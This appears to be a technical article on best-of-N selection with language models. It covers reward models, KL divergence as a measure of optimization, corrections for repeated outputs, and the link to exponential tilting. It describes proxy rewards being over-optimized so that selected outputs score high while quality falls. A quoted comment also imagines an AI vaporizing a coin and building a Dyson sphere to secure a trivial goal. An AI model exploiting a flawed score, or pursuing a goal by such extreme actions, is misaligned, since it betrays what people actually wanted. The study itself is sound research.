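# Best-of-N selection as a measure of optimization pressure on language model outputs

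## What is best-of-N selection?

Best-of-N selection is a method for getting better outputs from a language model without retraining it. A program draws N outputs for the same prompt, scores each one with a second model and keeps the output with the highest score. Engineers use the method to improve answers and to produce training data. A larger N selects more strongly for a high score, so researchers also increase N to study how this pressure affects the quality they wanted the score to measure.

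### Language models and reward models

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the output ends. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked, so the model defines a probability distribution over complete outputs for each prompt. Researchers call such a distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and they call the distribution before any selection the base policy. Selection works because two outputs drawn for the same prompt usually differ, and one is often better than the other.

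Someone or something has to tell the better draws from the worse ones, and people are too slow and expensive to do it for every prompt. The usual substitute is a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number for how good the output is. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built an influential one at OpenAI. They showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two candidate summaries, asked which was better, and collected nearly 65,000 such comparisons. They then took a language model, added a layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for post x and summary y, and trained it on the comparisons. Where a labeler preferred summary y⁺ to summary y⁻, training minimizes

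loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts the difference between two summaries' scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first summary. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The formula uses only the difference, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

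Such a score predicts labelers' choices imperfectly because the model has limited capacity and learns from a limited number of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of summaries. Some of its errors are easy to find. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time. The same model scored a post's title higher than the title repeated twice in only 58% of cases. It did well on other tests, and almost always caught summaries that swapped the roles of the people involved.

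Labelers' judgments are also an imperfect measure of quality. In the same project, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

Selection therefore maximizes a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that people want. It is hard to measure at scale, so in many experiments researchers treat a second, fixed reward model as the true reward and call it the "gold" reward model.

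### The procedure, with an example

For a prompt x, best-of-N selection has three steps:

1. Draw N outputs y₁, …, y_N independently from the base policy.
2. Compute the proxy reward r(x, yᵢ) of each output.
3. Return the output with the highest proxy reward and discard the others.

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and N is 4. The numbers below are invented. True quality is the mark out of ten that a careful physicist would give each answer.

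| Answer | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| A. Two plain sentences: air scatters blue light more strongly than red | 1.1 | 9 |
| B. Three polished paragraphs: the sky reflects the colour of the sea | 1.9 | 2 |
| C. "Because of the way air affects sunlight" | 0.2 | 4 |
| D. A remark about the weather | −1.3 | 1 |

Selection returns B, which is fluent, long and wrong, even though the reward model puts four of the six possible pairs in the right order. That is about the rate at which Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labelers on summaries of news articles (66.5%). Selection uses only the top-ranked answer, so one badly overrated answer is enough to spoil the result.

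This is a case of Goodhart's law, a principle from economics. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, 2022) quotes it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score can track quality well across ordinary outputs but poorly among the few selected for scoring highest. For instance, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, a proxy score kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell.

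### Where the method came from and who uses it now

Choosing among candidates with a learned score is older than today's language models. Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward model to "learning to rank", a line of work that engineers had used to order search results. Best-of-N selection is therefore also called reranking. It is sometimes called rejection sampling too, though that name is less helpful.

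The 2020 summarization project used best-of-N selection mostly to test how well different automatic measures of summary quality hold up under optimization. Researchers selected summaries with N as high as 2,048, using either a reward model or ROUGE (an older measure based on word overlap with a reference summary), and then had people judge the winners.

A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used best-of-N selection for the main results in *WebGPT*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best of 64 answers to an unselected answer from the same model 68% of the time. The figure was 58% when the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights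 so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The comparison was not quite even, since 64 attempts use much more computation per question than one. Nakano and colleagues also pointed out that the model can visit many more websites in 64 attempts, and the reward model can judge afterwards which visits were useful.

Best-of-N selection is still widely used, both to produce answers and to train models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model solved 77.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with a single attempt at each. The score rose to 82.0% when Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the existing tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick from the rest.

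Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, applied selection to whole runs of an AI agent. GPT-5.5 attempted each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, five times, and a different language model scored the runs. Selection raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1% on the same runs, so the scoring model achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. Selection can also help a small model match a larger one. Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, ran a small coding model eight times per problem and used tests to choose among the attempts. It matched or beat a model more than four times larger on four benchmarks.

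In training, the next model learns to imitate the selected outputs. This is appealing partly because people find it much easier to pick a good answer than to write one, and a reward model can do the picking for them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that Meta's Llama 2 was trained this way. More recently, in *C2* (2026), researchers drew eight responses per prompt, had a reward model choose one, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the chosen responses.

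Other developers replace the reward model with a check for correctness. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents that act in the physical world, drew four chains of reasoning per question and required the final answer to pass an automatic check. *Marathoner* (2026) used a stricter filter for long agent tasks. It accepted only runs that passed every test, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 40,820 successful runs. This kind of filter is related to best-of-N selection but not identical, although both are called "rejection sampling", because it keeps every output that passes, however many or few there are.

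### Why researchers study optimization with it

Best-of-N selection is attractive partly because N is its only setting. Reinforcement learning has many settings, and its outcome depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, training maximizes the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them, or transforming them in any other way that preserves their order, doesn't change which output wins. This allows measures with quite different scales, such as ROUGE and a reward model, to be compared on equal terms.

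The method also does not change the model's weights. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model as a reranker rather than a training objective. Every output that selection returns is one that the base policy could already have produced. If quality gets worse as N grows, the cause is therefore the score, or what it selects from the available outputs, rather than a failed training run.

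Finally, the distribution of the winner's score is easy to calculate. Let F(y) be the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than y. The winner scores no higher than y only if all N draws do, and because the draws are independent, the probability is F(y)^N. With N = 16, the chance that the winner comes from the top tenth of outputs by proxy reward is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Ties aside, this holds for any model, prompt and reward model.

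Measurement takes little compute for a related reason. One batch of scored outputs yields an estimate for every N up to the size of the batch because, as OpenAI explains, one can average over all the subsets of size N. The four answers about the sky illustrate this. A single answer picked at random has an average true quality of 4. Taking the higher-scored answer from each of the six possible pairs raises the average to 4.7. Doing the same with the four possible trios lowers it to 3.8, and the highest-scored of all four answers has a true quality of only 2.

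### KL divergence, nats and bits

N is a convenient dial, but it belongs to one method. Reinforcement learning has no N, and comparing the two requires a measure of optimization that applies to both. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far a probability distribution has moved. Write p for the distribution before optimization and q for the distribution after it. Then

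KL(q ‖ p) = the average of log( q(y) / p(y) ), over outputs y drawn from q.

The ratio q(y) / p(y) is the factor by which optimization has changed the probability of output y. The KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is the average logarithm of this factor over outputs sampled from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It generally differs from KL(p ‖ q).

Rolling a die illustrates how KL divergence is measured in bits. Each face of a fair die has probability 1/6. If we roll until an even number comes up and keep only that roll, 2, 4 and 6 each have probability 1/3, and the other faces have probability 0. The ratio of new to old probability is 2 for every roll we could keep, so the KL divergence is log 2, which is 1 bit when the logarithm is base 2. If we instead roll until a six comes up, the ratio is 6 and the KL divergence is about 2.58 bits.

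If selection means sampling until an output falls in some acceptable set, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the set's original probability. Accepting only the best half of outputs gives a divergence of one bit, the best quarter gives two bits, and the best thousandth gives roughly ten. Theoretical work mostly uses natural logarithms, which give the divergence in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so waiting for an even roll of a die gives 0.69 nats, and waiting for a six gives 1.79.

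Best-of-N selection is a softer kind of pressure, since a poor output can still win if all the draws are poor. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with what amounts to a fair coin, where the score favours heads. With N = 2, tails survives only if both tosses come up tails, so heads has probability 3/4 and tails 1/4. Heads has become 1.5 times as likely and tails half as likely. The KL divergence is

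3/4 × log₂ 1.5 + 1/4 × log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.19 bits, or 0.13 nats.

If best-of-N selection is applied to flips of a fair coin, with heads preferred, the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.99 bits at N = 10. It can't exceed one bit for any N, because selection can at most make the result heads every time. A language model usually has so many possible outputs that the limit is much higher, and for moderate N the KL divergence stays close to log N − (N − 1)/N nats.

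## How much optimization does a given N apply?

### Optimization measured in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed measuring, in bits, how strongly a mind or any other process steers events towards particular outcomes. Given a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to count them, the measure takes the fraction that are at least as good as the one the process reached. The score is the base-2 logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal, so a process that lands in the best millionth of all possibilities scores about 20 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when the fraction is tiny. In Yudkowsky's example, getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion shuffles.

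Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, so it doesn't work for text. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead defines the score as the negative logarithm of the probability of doing at least this well by default. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and the process reaches the second best, that probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits.

Readers of that essay disagreed about where the default distribution should come from. One argued that choosing it is basically the whole problem, since a taco is much easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. Best-of-N selection largely avoids this difficulty because the base policy is the default, and a program can sample from it and compute the probability of any text. With this default, the bits count only what selection adds to the base policy, not how improbable a fluent paragraph is compared with shuffled letters.

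A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that its measure does not include the number of trials. Another reader distinguished power, which an observer can judge from the result, from effort or "pressure", which depends on how the search works. In best-of-N selection, N measures effort, and we can calculate almost exactly how many bits of optimization a given N yields.

### The cost of a strict cutoff

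It helps to start with a simpler kind of selection, in which a program draws outputs until one scores in the top fraction p of the base policy's outputs, and returns that one. As with the die, every output that can still be returned becomes more likely by the same factor, here 1/p, so

KL = log(1/p).

This is the same number that Yudkowsky's measure gives to an output sitting exactly at the cutoff.

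The two measures treat luck differently. When there are many possible outputs, a single unselected draw averages 1 nat on Yudkowsky's measure, because half of all draws land in the better half, a quarter in the best quarter, and so on. KL divergence compares whole distributions, so it is zero without selection.

### Deriving the formula for best-of-N

Best-of-N selection has no fixed cutoff, so the factor varies from output to output. The derivation takes four steps.

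1. Replace each output's score with its rank u, the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher. An output with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the base policy produces. If ties are negligible, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1: a tenth of all draws have a rank above 0.9, whatever the prompt or the reward model.

2. Find the distribution of the winner's rank. As explained earlier, the winner ranks no higher than u with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density N·u^(N−1).

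3. Compare this with a single draw, whose density is 1 at every rank. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by N·u^(N−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this for the outputs themselves as well as for their ranks. With N = 4, an output at the very top becomes four times as likely and one in the middle becomes half as likely. The break-even rank is about 0.63.

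4. Average the logarithm of that factor over winners:

KL = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u for the winner).

The remaining average is the integral of N·u^(N−1)·log u from 0 to 1, which is −1/N by integration by parts. So

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For large N, the KL divergence between best-of-N outputs and the model's original outputs is about one nat less than log N, the divergence produced by keeping only the top 1/N of outputs. The best of N draws usually comes from roughly that region, but all N draws miss the top 1/N with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N.

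The missing amount is one nat because of how far winners typically fall below the top rank. If the winner's rank is u = 1 − s/N and N is large, the factor N·u^(N−1) is close to N·e^(−s), whose logarithm is log N − s. The average winner has rank N/(N + 1), so s averages about 1.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) | Strict cutoff at the top 1/N (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 2.00 |
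| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 4.00 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 9.97 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 18.5 | 19.9 |

Doubling N adds log 2 − 1/(2N) nats, which is always less than one bit but approaches it as N grows. Going from 1 draw to 2 adds 0.28 bits, and going from 64 to 128 adds 0.99. The number of draws needed therefore grows exponentially with the amount of optimization. By this formula, the 2,048 summaries that Stiennon and colleagues drew per post apply 6.6 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws. For this reason, OpenAI considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization and uses reinforcement learning for more.

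Selecting more often is one way around the slow growth. Beirami and colleagues analyse a blockwise method, which generates N candidates for the next block of text, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. The KL divergence is then at most the number of blocks times (log N − (N − 1)/N). With N = 4 and an output of 20 blocks, the limit is 12.7 nats. That is close to the figure for choosing among a million complete outputs, but the blockwise method generates only four outputs' worth of text. However, the reward model has to score unfinished text.

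### What happens when outputs repeat

For several years researchers used log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N selection. Beirami and colleagues proved in a 2025 ICML paper that it is only an upper bound.

The derivation goes wrong in its first step, which assumes that ties are negligible. A language model chooses from discrete tokens, so each text has a definite probability, and a text with probability 0.2 occupies a range of ranks 0.2 wide. In the simplest case, Beirami and colleagues' coin described earlier, heads scores higher than tails and occupies every rank from 0.5 to 1. The formula gives a head at rank 0.99 a much larger increase in probability than a head at rank 0.51, but they are the same output, so selection cannot favor one over the other.

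The exact value is easy to work out. Tails wins only if all N tosses are tails, which has probability t = 1/2^N. The KL divergence is then

KL = log 2 − h(t), where h(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t).

As N grows, t and h(t) shrink towards zero, and the divergence approaches its limit of log 2, or one bit, while the formula's value keeps rising.

| N | Exact KL divergence (bits) | log N − (N − 1)/N (bits) |
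|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 8.52 |

A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* makes the same point with the example of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't come up heads on its next toss. The AI can exert at most about one bit of optimization, because more effort can't improve the outcome once heads is ruled out. This holds even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) to power its search for proof that the coin is gone.

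*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof, which explains why the formula log N − (N − 1)/N never underestimates the KL divergence. The proof relies on the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same operation to samples from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Ranks on a continuous scale have exactly the divergence given by the formula. Turning ranks into texts merges many ranks into one text, which can reduce the divergence but not increase it. The formula is exact when no ranks are merged, for instance when each output has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

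### When the formula is accurate

How much the formula overstates the divergence depends on how often the base policy produces the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the overstatement is at most 2N(N − 1)c nats, where c is the probability that two independent draws are identical. N draws form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so this bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs. The error is therefore small when a batch of N outputs rarely contains a duplicate.

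Long outputs easily meet this condition. If no single text has a probability above one in a billion, the error at N = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. The bound is conservative, and a few duplicates don't necessarily add much error. When Beirami and colleagues computed exact values for sets of 10 to 10,000 equally likely outputs, the divergence levelled off only once N was about as large as the number of outputs. Beyond that point, the gap between the formula and the actual divergence grows without limit. With 100 equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and 12.8 at a million.

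When outputs aren't equally likely, the ceiling depends on the probability of the highest-scoring one. As N grows, selection returns that output nearly every time, and the divergence approaches the negative logarithm of its original probability, though this may require a large N. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the best of five possible outputs has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. Unlike the smooth logarithmic curve, the divergence in this example levels off twice. It soon reaches a plateau near 1.4 nats, where selection is almost always picking the best of the four common outputs. It climbs again only when N nears 10,000 and the rare output starts to turn up, and it ends at about 9.2 nats.

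Real prompts can cause the same problem at small N. Beirami and colleagues tested four prompts on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's estimate was already well above the true value at N = 20. This was a demanding test because they scored each response by its probability under the model, so the winner was by design a common answer. But they saw similar trends when they rewarded short responses instead.

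The correction favours best-of-N selection, which may reach a given reward with less KL divergence, and never with more, than graphs based on the formula show. For the same reason, a published claim that quality peaked at a certain number of nats of best-of-N selection may overstate how much optimization it took to reach that peak. The error is probably small for paragraph-length summaries and could be large for one-word answers.

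### Estimating the divergence from samples

A researcher who suspects that outputs repeat can estimate the divergence instead of relying on the formula. Beirami and colleagues' estimator needs one extra number, the probability ε that the base policy gives to the winning text. This is the product of its token probabilities. They begin with a rough version:

log( (1 − (1 − ε)^N) / ε ).

The numerator is the probability that this text appears at least once among N draws, which is an upper bound on its probability of being selected. Dividing by ε gives the largest factor by which selection could have raised the text's probability. On average, the log of this factor never underestimates the divergence, but for rare texts it is near log N, about a nat too high.

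Their final estimator corrects this by blending two cases. Let m = (1 − ε)^N be the probability that N fresh draws would miss the winning text altogether. Then the estimate is

m × [log N + (N − 1) log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + (1 − m) × log( (1 − m) / ε ).

When the winning text is very rare, m is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the familiar formula. When the text is common enough to appear in almost every batch, m is close to 0 and the estimate is close to log(1/ε), the ceiling described above. For ten tosses of a coin, the estimate is 0.687 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.685 and 1.403 from the formula.

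The estimate always lies between zero and the formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that its average is never below the true divergence. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. The estimate can vary a lot between batches when it depends on whether a rare, high-scoring text appears, so a researcher has to average over many batches.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studies a newer estimator for soft best-of-N, which draws N outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(β × score). A larger β favours high scores more strongly. If λ₁, …, λ_N are those probabilities, the estimate is the sum of λᵢ log(Nλᵢ). It needs only the scores, so it works even when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. Its average is never below the true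 divergence, and is at most log 2 above the value that the divergence approaches as N grows with β held fixed.

This is less helpful for ordinary best-of-N selection, which is the limit of large β. One of the probabilities is then 1 and the rest are 0, so the estimate is log N, which is about a nat worse than the formula it would replace.

Phan and colleagues also ran an experiment with eight possible outputs, in which they held the base policy, N and β fixed and changed only which outputs received the high scores. The divergence was small when outputs that were already common scored highest, and much larger when rare ones did. An earlier bound by Aminian and colleagues gave the same figure in every case because it uses only N, β and the range of the scores.

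### How often the winner beats an unselected output

Some researchers report a win rate alongside or instead of KL divergence. The win rate is the probability that a selected output scores higher than a fresh, unselected output for the same prompt, counting ties as half. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most N/(N + 1) for best-of-N selection. To see why, suppose we draw N + 1 outputs and set one aside at random as the opponent. If there are no ties, each output is equally likely to have the highest score, so the opponent beats the best of the other N with probability 1/(N + 1).

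The limit on the win rate is 80% for N = 4, 98.5% for N = 64 and 99.9% for N = 1,000. Win rates therefore stop being informative long before KL divergence does. Between N = 64 and N = 1,000, the limit rises by less than 1.5 percentage points, while the divergence nearly doubles. Repeated outputs also lower the win rate. In the coin example, it never exceeds 75%, because even if the selected output is certain to be heads, the output it is compared with is also heads half the time, which produces a tie.

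These percentages apply to the proxy reward used for selection and don't predict what people will prefer. Nakano and colleagues found that people preferred the best of 64 WebGPT answers to an unselected one 68% of the time. By the reward model's own scores, the best of 64 would win 98.5% of the time if there were no ties.

Win rates can also be used to compare best-of-N selection with a strict cutoff. Best-of-64 has a divergence of 3.17 nats. A cutoff with the same divergence keeps the top 4.2% of outputs, which gives a win rate of 97.9% and takes 24 draws on average. Best-of-64 has a slightly higher win rate, 98.5%, but uses all 64 draws. Beirami and colleagues conclude more generally that best-of-N selection achieves a higher win rate than a cutoff at the same divergence, but a lower one for the same amount of computation. Setting the cutoff, however, requires knowing in advance what score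 marks the top 4.2% of outputs for the prompt.

### Whole texts or final answers

All the figures so far depend on what counts as a distinct output. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning and then an answer. If the whole text is the output, repeats are rare because two solutions almost never match word for word, so log N − (N − 1)/N is accurate. If only the final answer matters, there may be just a handful of outputs, or two if the question is whether the answer is right. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence measured on final answers can't be larger than the divergence measured on whole texts, and it is usually smaller because many texts share an answer.

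Take a model that gets a certain problem right 20% of the time, and suppose that the scoring model ranks every correct solution above every incorrect one and also prefers some correct solutions to others because of their style. With N = 16, the chance of a correct answer rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97%. Counting whole texts, the divergence is 1.84 nats. Counting only right and wrong answers, it is

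0.97 × log(0.97 / 0.2) + 0.03 × log(0.03 / 0.8) ≈ 1.44 nats.

The other roughly 0.39 nats went into choosing among solutions with the same result. The imbalance is much greater at N = 1,000. The figure for whole texts is 5.91 nats, but the figure for right and wrong answers has leveled off at log 5, or 1.61 nats, because the selected answer is almost always right. The remaining 4.3 nats or so select for style. If the scoring model favors odd styles, all of that optimization pushes the outputs toward them.

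When a verifier only passes or fails each solution, all correct solutions tie. If the program breaks ties at random, their relative probabilities stay the same. Selection then changes only the probability that the chosen solution is correct, and the divergence at N = 16 is 1.44 nats whichever way it is calculated. The same N can therefore apply different amounts of optimization to the same model, depending on how finely the score distinguishes between outputs.

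Counting only right and wrong answers also gives a minimum that applies to any method, including training. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which deals with models that learn from their own selected solutions to mathematics problems, uses the inequality in this way. If the base policy solves a problem with probability α and the new policy solves it with probability at least η, where η is greater than α, the divergence between the two policies must be at least

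η log(η/α) + (1 − η) log( (1 − η)/(1 − α) ).

If the base policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, reaching a 90% success rate requires a KL divergence from that policy of at least 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. Best-of-N selection with a perfect pass-or-fail verifier reaches 90% at exactly this minimum, but it needs about 2,300 draws.

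## How much reward does each unit of optimization buy?

If the proxy reward is the same as the true reward, drawing another sample can never make the selected output worse, because the new sample replaces the current best only if it scores higher. Each additional sample still tends to add less than the one before. Diminishing returns alone may therefore explain why true reward flattens as N grows, but they can't explain why it would fall.

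### A ceiling for normally distributed scores

Suppose the base policy p's scores for a prompt are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then any policy q whose KL divergence from p is K has an expected score of at most μ + σ√(2K), regardless of how q was produced.

1. Pick any t > 0 and consider the average of e^(t(r − μ)) over the base policy's outputs, where r is the score. This equals the average of e^(t(r − μ)) × p/q over outputs drawn from q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and the average of log(p/q) under q is −K, so

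 log( average of e^(t(r − μ)) under p ) ≥ t × gain − K,

 where the gain is the expected score under q minus μ.

2. For normal scores, the left-hand side is t²σ²/2. Rearranging gives

 gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

3. This holds for every t, so choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use this argument for policies that learn from preference data. Only the second step relies on normality, so Mroueh obtains the same ceiling for all "sub-Gaussian" scores, meaning those for which the left-hand side is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. No algorithm can exceed this ceiling for such scores.

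Because of the square root, each nat raises the limit on the expected score by less than the one before. The first nat can raise the expected score by up to 1.41σ. The second adds 0.59σ to that limit, and the tenth adds only 0.23σ.

### How close best-of-N comes

For normal scores, the expected gain from best-of-N selection is σ times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for this, which for the maximum is

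N × ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. The integral has no simple closed form for large N, but a computer evaluates it easily. The table compares the result with the ceiling at the same KL divergence, taking K = log N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-N gain (in σ) | Ceiling (in σ) | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
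| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 95% |

Best-of-N selection gets close to the most reward possible for its divergence, but it needs many draws. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds 0.73σ of reward, less than half the gain from the first ten draws.

The reason is how thin the tail of a bell curve is. The best of N draws usually lands somewhere near the top 1/N of outputs. The top 10% of a normal distribution starts 1.28σ above the mean, the top 1% at 2.33σ, the top 0.1% at 3.09σ and the top 0.01% at 3.72σ. Every tenfold increase in rarity covers a shorter distance than the one before. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, center the maximum of N standard normal draws at

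√(2 log N) − (log log N + log 4π) / (2√(2 log N)),

which is 2.37 for N = 100 and 3.12 for N = 1,000. The averages in the table are slightly higher because the maximum is occasionally much larger than usual.

Doubling the ceiling requires four times the divergence. Starting from N = 100, the divergence would have to rise from 3.62 nats to 14.5, which takes about 5 million draws.

### Exponential tilting, the method that reaches the ceiling

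The proof also identifies the best possible policy. Its first step loses nothing when e^(tr) × p/q is the same for every output, which happens when

q(y) = p(y) × e^(t × r(y)) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This reweighting is called exponential tilting, and t sets its strength. If one output scores a point higher than another, tilting with t = 1 multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e (about 2.7). *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the tilted policy is the only one that achieves the highest expected score for its KL divergence. The result doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed.

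Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in effect trains a model toward this policy. If training maximizes the expected score minus λ times the divergence, the ideal solution is the tilt with t = 1/λ. At that point, a small increase in divergence raises the best achievable expected score by about λ times the increase. Stronger tilts correspond to smaller λ, so returns diminish for any distribution of scores that can be tilted.

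Tilting a normal distribution raises its mean by tσ² and leaves its width unchanged. Best-of-N selection also narrows the distribution. The best of 100 draws has a standard deviation of about 0.43σ, down from σ for a single draw. Best-of-100 raises the mean by 2.51σ and uses 3.62 nats, while a tilt would need only 3.14 nats for the same increase. The extra 0.47 or so that best-of-100 uses makes the winner's score more predictable without raising its mean. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that under strong assumptions best-of-N selection approximates a tilt whose strength is Ma and Tian's expression divided by σ.

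A program can't easily sample from the tilted policy, because Z is a sum over every possible output, but it can estimate the policy's average score. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) draw outputs from the base policy, weight each by e^(tr) and take the weighted average of their scores. They find that this usually needs fewer than a thousand outputs per prompt, though strong tilts need more because a few high-scoring outputs then carry most of the weight.

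### Is best-of-N selection nearly optimal in general?

The factor derived earlier for an output at rank u, N·u^(N−1), equals N·e^((N−1) log u). Best-of-N selection is therefore always an exponential tilt of the logarithm of the rank, rather than of the score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, if no two outputs tie, best-of-N selection matches an exponential tilt of the score only when the score is a rising linear function of log u. Such scores have a hard maximum and a long tail of bad outputs. For scores with any other distribution, the question is how much best-of-N selection loses by using only ranks.

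Best-of-N achieves almost the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence from the base model. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show that the win rate equals the selected output's average rank, u, on a scale from 0 to 1 among the base model's outputs. The best policy therefore reweights those outputs in proportion to e^(cu) for some constant c. By their formulas, which assume that ties are negligible, the highest possible win rate at the divergence of best-of-2 is 67.6%, and best-of-2 reaches 66.7%. At N = 10 the difference is about 0.04 percentage points. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* likewise finds that a well-chosen N is statistically and computationally optimal for win rate, under mild conditions on the base policy and the reward model.

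Researchers disagree about whether win rate is the right goal. Gui and colleagues argue that comparisons show only which output is better, so any increasing transformation of the score would fit the comparisons equally well and the average score has no fixed meaning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that a relative measure can miss an absolute failure. For example, a response that opens with "I cannot help with that" and then gives harmful instructions might beat one that gives them straight away, but both are unsafe. This objection is persuasive when scores have a meaning of their own, such as the number of checklist items an answer satisfies.

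The theoretical results on expected score are weaker than they first appear. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection and tilting become equivalent for very long outputs, but they assume that the model picks each token independently and that the score is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* allows each token to depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and the score to depend on neighboring contexts. Both proofs let N grow exponentially with the length of the output. At 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token answer would need e^30 draws, or about ten trillion. Both proofs show only that the divergence between the two policies, divided by the length, goes to zero.

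Mroueh drops the assumptions about tokens and requires only that scores lie between −M and M. The divergence of best-of-N selection from the tilted policy is then at most

√(2π) × Mt × (e^(2Mt) − 1) / √N,

where t is the strength of the tilt whose divergence is log N. The √N seems to guarantee that the two policies converge, but t also depends on N. A tilt of strength t has a divergence of at most 2Mt, so e^(2Mt) is at least N. The bound is therefore at least 8.2 nats at N = 10 and keeps rising, even though best-of-10 is at most 1.4 nats from the base policy.

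Simulations are more encouraging. When Yang and colleagues generated random base policies and scores over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between best-of-N selection and tilting never exceeded 0.01 nats for N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

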